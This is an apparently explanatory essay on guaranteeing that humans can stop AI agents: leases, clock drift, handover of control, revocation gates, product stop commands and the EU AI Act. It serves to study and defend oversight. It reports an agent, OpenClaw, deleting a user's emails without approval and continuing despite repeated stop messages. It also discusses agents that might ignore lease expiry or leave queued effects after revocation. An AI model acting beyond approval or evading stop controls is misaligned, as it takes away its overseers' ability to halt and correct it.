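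The agent counts from its request, and the overseer's app counts from the grant, which always comes later. This protects her against delays. If a grant takes 50 seconds to arrive, the agent can use it for at most ten seconds, and if it takes an hour, the agent can't use it at all. If the agent counted from when the grant arrived, a late grant could restore its permission long after she had pressed "stop". The numbers on requests and grants keep the agent from mistaking an old grant for the answer to a newer request.

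How long does she have to wait before she can be sure that the permission has lapsed? Suppose each clock may run up to 1% fast or slow. The agent's clock, at its slowest, takes 60/0.99 = 60.61 real seconds to count to 60. The agent sent its request before the app issued the grant, so its permission is over within 60.61 real seconds of the grant. The app's clock, at its fastest, counts 60.61 × 1.01 = 61.21 seconds in that time. So once the app has counted about 61.2 seconds since its last grant, she knows that the agent no longer has permission to write. For a lease of T seconds and clocks that are off by at most a fraction r, the wait is

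T × (1 + r)/(1 − r).

She can be sure after this wait whatever happened to the messages:

| What happens to the messages | When the agent stops |
|---|---|
| "Stop" arrives | On arrival, or earlier if its lease has run out |
| "Stop" goes missing, but the last grant arrived | 60 seconds after the request for that grant, by the agent's clock |
| "Stop" and the last grant both go missing | Earlier, when the previous lease runs out |

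Gray and Cheriton point out that the clocks don't have to agree on the time of day as long as their drift has a known limit, because the two parties can describe the lease by its length. They warn that if the granter's clock runs too fast, or the holder's too slow, the holder may keep acting on a lease that the granter considers expired. The opposite errors only create extra traffic. If the agent's server froze for five minutes and its clock stopped too, the agent would resume with a lease that seemed valid, so the company needs a clock that keeps running through a freeze.

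A lease works on a lossy channel because, as in the "OK" procedure, the permission would lapse even if no message ever arrived. But a lease doesn't create common knowledge. When it runs out, the agent can't tell whether the overseer has issued a later grant that went missing, so the agent doesn't know when her wait will end.

The lease also keeps the agent stopped until the app issues a new grant, so she can edit the data for as long as she likes once the wait is over.

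The best lease length depends on how harmful an interruption is. Gray and Cheriton found that ten-second leases reduced the traffic for keeping copies consistent to about a tenth of what it was without leases, and that longer leases reduced it little further. The overseer is more concerned about needless halts than about traffic. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of being lost, independently of the others, and those that arrive do so within five seconds. A 60-second lease then lapses by accident only if three exchanges in a row fail, which happens about once in 67 eight-hour nights. With a 30-second lease, one failed exchange is enough, and the agent would halt about 37 times a night.

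A grant doesn't show that she is paying attention, since the app sends grants automatically as long as her phone is on and she hasn't pressed "stop". The company could set the app to ask her to tap every ten minutes and to stop granting leases if she doesn't respond. The agent would then also halt if she fell asleep.

### One thing after another

With a lease, the overseer can learn that the agent has stopped even if she doesn't hear from it. She can learn this sooner from a report. That is all she needs to know, but she may need deeper knowledge if other steps have to happen in between.

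Suppose an overseer decides to edit some tables, but the agent has to pause and then a backup program has to copy the tables before she can start. Ben-Zvi and Moses explain in *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (2013) that acting in order requires nested knowledge. When the overseer starts editing, she must know that the backup program knew that the agent knew about her decision. Each further step adds one level, so a finite sequence never requires common knowledge.

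On an asynchronous channel, the parties can get this knowledge only through a chain of messages that goes from her to the agent, then to the backup program and back to her. The chain may pass through others, but it has to reach these parties in this order. If she sends both orders at once and receives "paused" and "backup finished", she still doesn't know that the backup began after the pause. She could instead wait for the agent's report before sending the second order, and the chain would then go from the agent to the backup program through her phone.

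Clocks and limits on delay can replace some of these messages. On the five-second link, she could send "pause" at 02:00:00 and tell the backup program that she had done so. If the agent pauses on receipt, the backup program can start at 02:00:05 without hearing from the agent.

### Passing control without a gap

If control has to pass with no gap and no overlap, the agent must let go at the instant the overseer takes over. Like the generals, they then need common knowledge that they are acting, and Moses proves that they also need common knowledge of every condition for acting. For example, if the company allows the handover only after a backup, the completion of the backup must first become common knowledge, which ordinary channels can't provide.

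Common knowledge becomes possible when the parties share an exact clock and message delays are limited, and Ben-Zvi and Moses work out how soon it can be reached. The chain of messages must include a party whose message is sure to reach everyone else by the chosen time. Suppose several copies of the agent must all pause at the same instant. The overseer's message may take up to 30 seconds to reach the company's server, which can reach every copy within one second. If her message arrives after two seconds, the server can set the pause for second 3. If the server couldn't set the time, she would have to schedule the pause for second 31 to allow for the slowest possible delivery.

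The requirement is much easier to meet if the company accepts a gap in which nobody is in control. The overseer can then take over once she knows that the agent has let go, which she can learn from a report or an expired lease. With the 60-second lease and clocks that are off by up to 1%, the agent may stop as early as 59.4 real seconds after its last request, and the overseer may have to wait as long as 61.8 real seconds after the grant. The two are never in control at the same time, and if the grant arrived, the gap lasts at most 2.4 seconds plus the time between the request and the grant.

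Some tasks need an overlap instead. If someone always has to watch for alarms, the agent should keep watching until it knows that the overseer has started. If her message is lost, they both watch, which does no harm. On an ordinary channel, the company can rule out the gap or the overlap, but not both.

The handover of control can, however, be confined to a single place. Suppose the gate in front of the database keeps one record of who may write, and changes it from "agent" to "overseer" in a single step. The database then always has exactly one authorised writer. The overseer and the agent learn of the change later and may briefly both think that the agent is still in control, but the gate blocks anything the agent tries to write. Neither of them needs to know who is in control for this to work, because the gate checks only its own record.

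Requiring that neither side proceed unless both will is the generals' problem, and the same limits apply to each kind of channel. If the company can accept a small chance that only one side acts, it can use the randomised procedure with the secret number.

A single program could again do better by waiting for approval from both parties, then switching the website and closing the old database itself. This works if one system controls both the website and the database, so that the program can change them in one indivisible step. If the program has to send commands to two separate systems over links that may fail, the generals' problem returns between the program and those systems.

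### When stopping does harm

With a lease, every long outage halts the agent. If the overseer's phone has no signal for 40 minutes, the agent is halted for nearly all of that time, even if she wanted it to continue. If the outage comes late in the night, the database may not be ready when the office opens. The company could use a longer lease, but then she would also wait longer for the agent to halt after she pressed "stop".

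An agent that halts halfway through a step may leave things worse than if it had never started, for example if it has deleted the original table but not finished checking the copy. One remedy is to divide the work into steps that each end in a safe state, and to let the agent begin a step only if it is sure to finish before its lease runs out. Both the lease and the time limit for stopping must then be longer than the longest uninterruptible step. If that step can take eight minutes, the overseer cannot guarantee to stop the agent within eight minutes.

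She can stop it sooner if the database can undo unfinished work. Many databases can treat a group of changes as a unit and discard them all if the last one never arrives. This doesn't work for an email the agent has already sent.

Some work has no safe stopping point, and halting it partway through causes an accident. The company then has to let the agent continue when it hears nothing from the overseer, so if the channel can lose messages, there is no guarantee of how soon the overseer can stop the agent. The company can reduce the danger by making the link more reliable or by having someone supervise the agent on site.

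### An expiry that the agent cannot ignore

So far the lease has relied on the agent to stop when its time is up. An agent whose real aim is hidden from the overseer might not stop, and an honest one with a bug might not either. Even an agent that follows the rule can cause trouble if it starts a ten-minute deletion just before its lease runs out and the database keeps running the command after the lease ends.

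The company can avoid relying on the agent by letting the gate hold the lease. The gate requests the grants, counts the 60 seconds and then blocks all writing. Once the overseer has waited 61.2 seconds, she knows that the gate will accept nothing more from the agent, but she doesn't know whether the agent has stopped trying.

Blocking new commands isn't enough to end an agent's authority if the agent can leave work behind. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent queues a job and makes a reservation with an outside service. Its controller then cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and sees that the agent's process has ended. All three signs that the agent has stopped are accurate, but its authority still has an effect because another program can pick up the job and turn the reservation into a purchase.

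Zhu and Wang propose placing a barrier at every system that can carry out a protected action and accounting for anything in transit between those systems. The procedure returns "yes", meaning the authority has ended, only if the evidence is complete. Otherwise it returns "indeterminate", and no amount of waiting turns that into a "yes". In their tests, late effects got through when they only cancelled work or only stopped issuing new authority, but not when the receiving system also had a barrier. A service that offers no way to check or block pending work, and no expiry or final receipt, can never contribute to a "yes".

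The lease's 61.2 seconds apply only to systems that check the lease. If the agent has scheduled a deletion inside the database for 04:00, the database must check the lease again then. Expiry also doesn't undo what has already happened. As *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out, revoking access can prevent future reads, but it can't recall information that someone has already received.

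*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which each agent has a lasting identity but only short-lived, narrow permissions. However, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found ways to grant and check permissions in the literature, but almost none to revoke them while an agent is running or let them expire.

### What products and rules provide

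Many agent products offer approval requests and a stop command, but these controls may be less reliable than they appear. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found none in which pausing, cancelling and timing out all blocked every further effect. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework, which added about a millisecond to each write.

Such failures depend partly on how often the software checks for a stop request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* compares checking once per step, which adds little overhead but may let an action run after the stop request, with checking before every action and every request to the model. It recommends testing a stop in each phase of the agent's work and repeating the hardest cases thirty times to catch errors that depend on timing.

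An overseer's guarantees depend heavily on how a product handles messages. OpenClaw, for example, is an agent that people instruct through chat apps. According to its *Command queue*, a message that arrives while the agent is working normally reaches the model before its next decision, but only after any running tools have finished, so the delay can last as long as the longest-running tool. Another setting makes a new message abort the current run. OpenClaw can also continue a task after the user's device disconnects, whereas under a lease it would have to stop unless the user renewed its permission. It does check before each later action whether the user's permissions still hold.

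*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for more. It says people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, using mechanisms outside its reasoning that it can't tamper with. Whoever controls the agent's environment should also undo its effects where necessary, not just halt it. A gate that holds the lease meets the demand for an outside mechanism. The demand for control "at any point" is harder to meet, because the overseer's command takes time to arrive and some actions can't be undone.

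Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which a database agent may not be. It requires that overseers be able to interrupt such a system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe-state requirement addresses the problem of halting midway, but the article sets no time limit and has no rule for a stop command that never arrives. A button that sends a single text would work on most nights, but guaranteeing that the system stops requires a lease or a dependable link.

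### The inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, could not stop the agent OpenClaw from her phone while it deleted her emails. According to her account and screenshots, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox, she reported, was so large that the software shortened the agent's working text and dropped the instruction.

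The screenshots also show Yue's attempts to intervene:

| Time | Yue's message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | Asks what is going on |
| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

The agent kept issuing commands, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The OECD entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails, though its summary is AI-generated.

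Two of the five guarantees failed. The agent acted without approval because the rule requiring approval was only in text that the software could drop. An agent that only has to suggest deletions can work with read-only access, which would have prevented it from deleting anything even if it forgot the rule.

The agent also didn't stop within a useful time, and a lost message was probably not the cause. Just afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) widened the list of phrases that trigger a stop. The release notes mention "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", so the software had probably treated these phrases as ordinary messages for the model to read later. In the terms used for channels, a message waiting to be read is still in transit, even if it has reached the right computer.

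According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, all three commands in the table would now abort a run. But the whole message must match a listed phrase, so "stop deleting my emails" would not work. A stop button would avoid this problem. If the mail account had also required a 60-second lease that Yue's phone could stop renewing, the deletions would have ended about a minute after the first attempt to stop them, even if the agent had ignored every message.

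### Requirements, assumptions and verdicts

The verdicts below assume that the agent follows the rules. If it might not, the company has to enforce the rules at the systems the agent uses, and the guarantees then cover only what those systems accept.

| Requirement | Who must know what | Assumptions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never acts without approval | The agent knows that the overseer has approved | One approval arrives, on any channel | Possible; a lost approval only delays the work |
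| The agent never acts on a withdrawn approval | The agent knows that she has not withdrawn it | She may withdraw at any moment, and her message takes time | Impossible if the agent ever acts; possible if approvals bind her for a set time or withdrawals count from arrival |
| The agent stops within a set time of her decision | Whenever it acts, the agent knows that she made no such decision longer ago than the limit | A bounded-delay channel, or a lease and clocks with limited drift | Possible even on a lossy channel, but a lease halts work during outages |
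| She knows that it has stopped | The overseer knows that it has stopped and will not resume by itself | Its report arrives, or its lease has run out | Possible on any channel with a lease |
| Control passes with no gap and no overlap | Both have common knowledge of the handover | An exactly shared clock and a known limit on delays | Impossible on ordinary channels, unless one system settles who is in control |
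| Control passes with no overlap, but a gap is allowed | Whoever takes over knows that the other has let go | A report arrives, or a lease has run out | Possible on any channel with a lease |
| Neither proceeds unless both will | Common knowledge to act at the same instant; ε-common or eventual common knowledge to act at different times | Messages are sure to arrive, with a known limit on delay if the parties must act close together | Impossible on a lossy channel if neither would act without messages; a small chance of failure is achievable |
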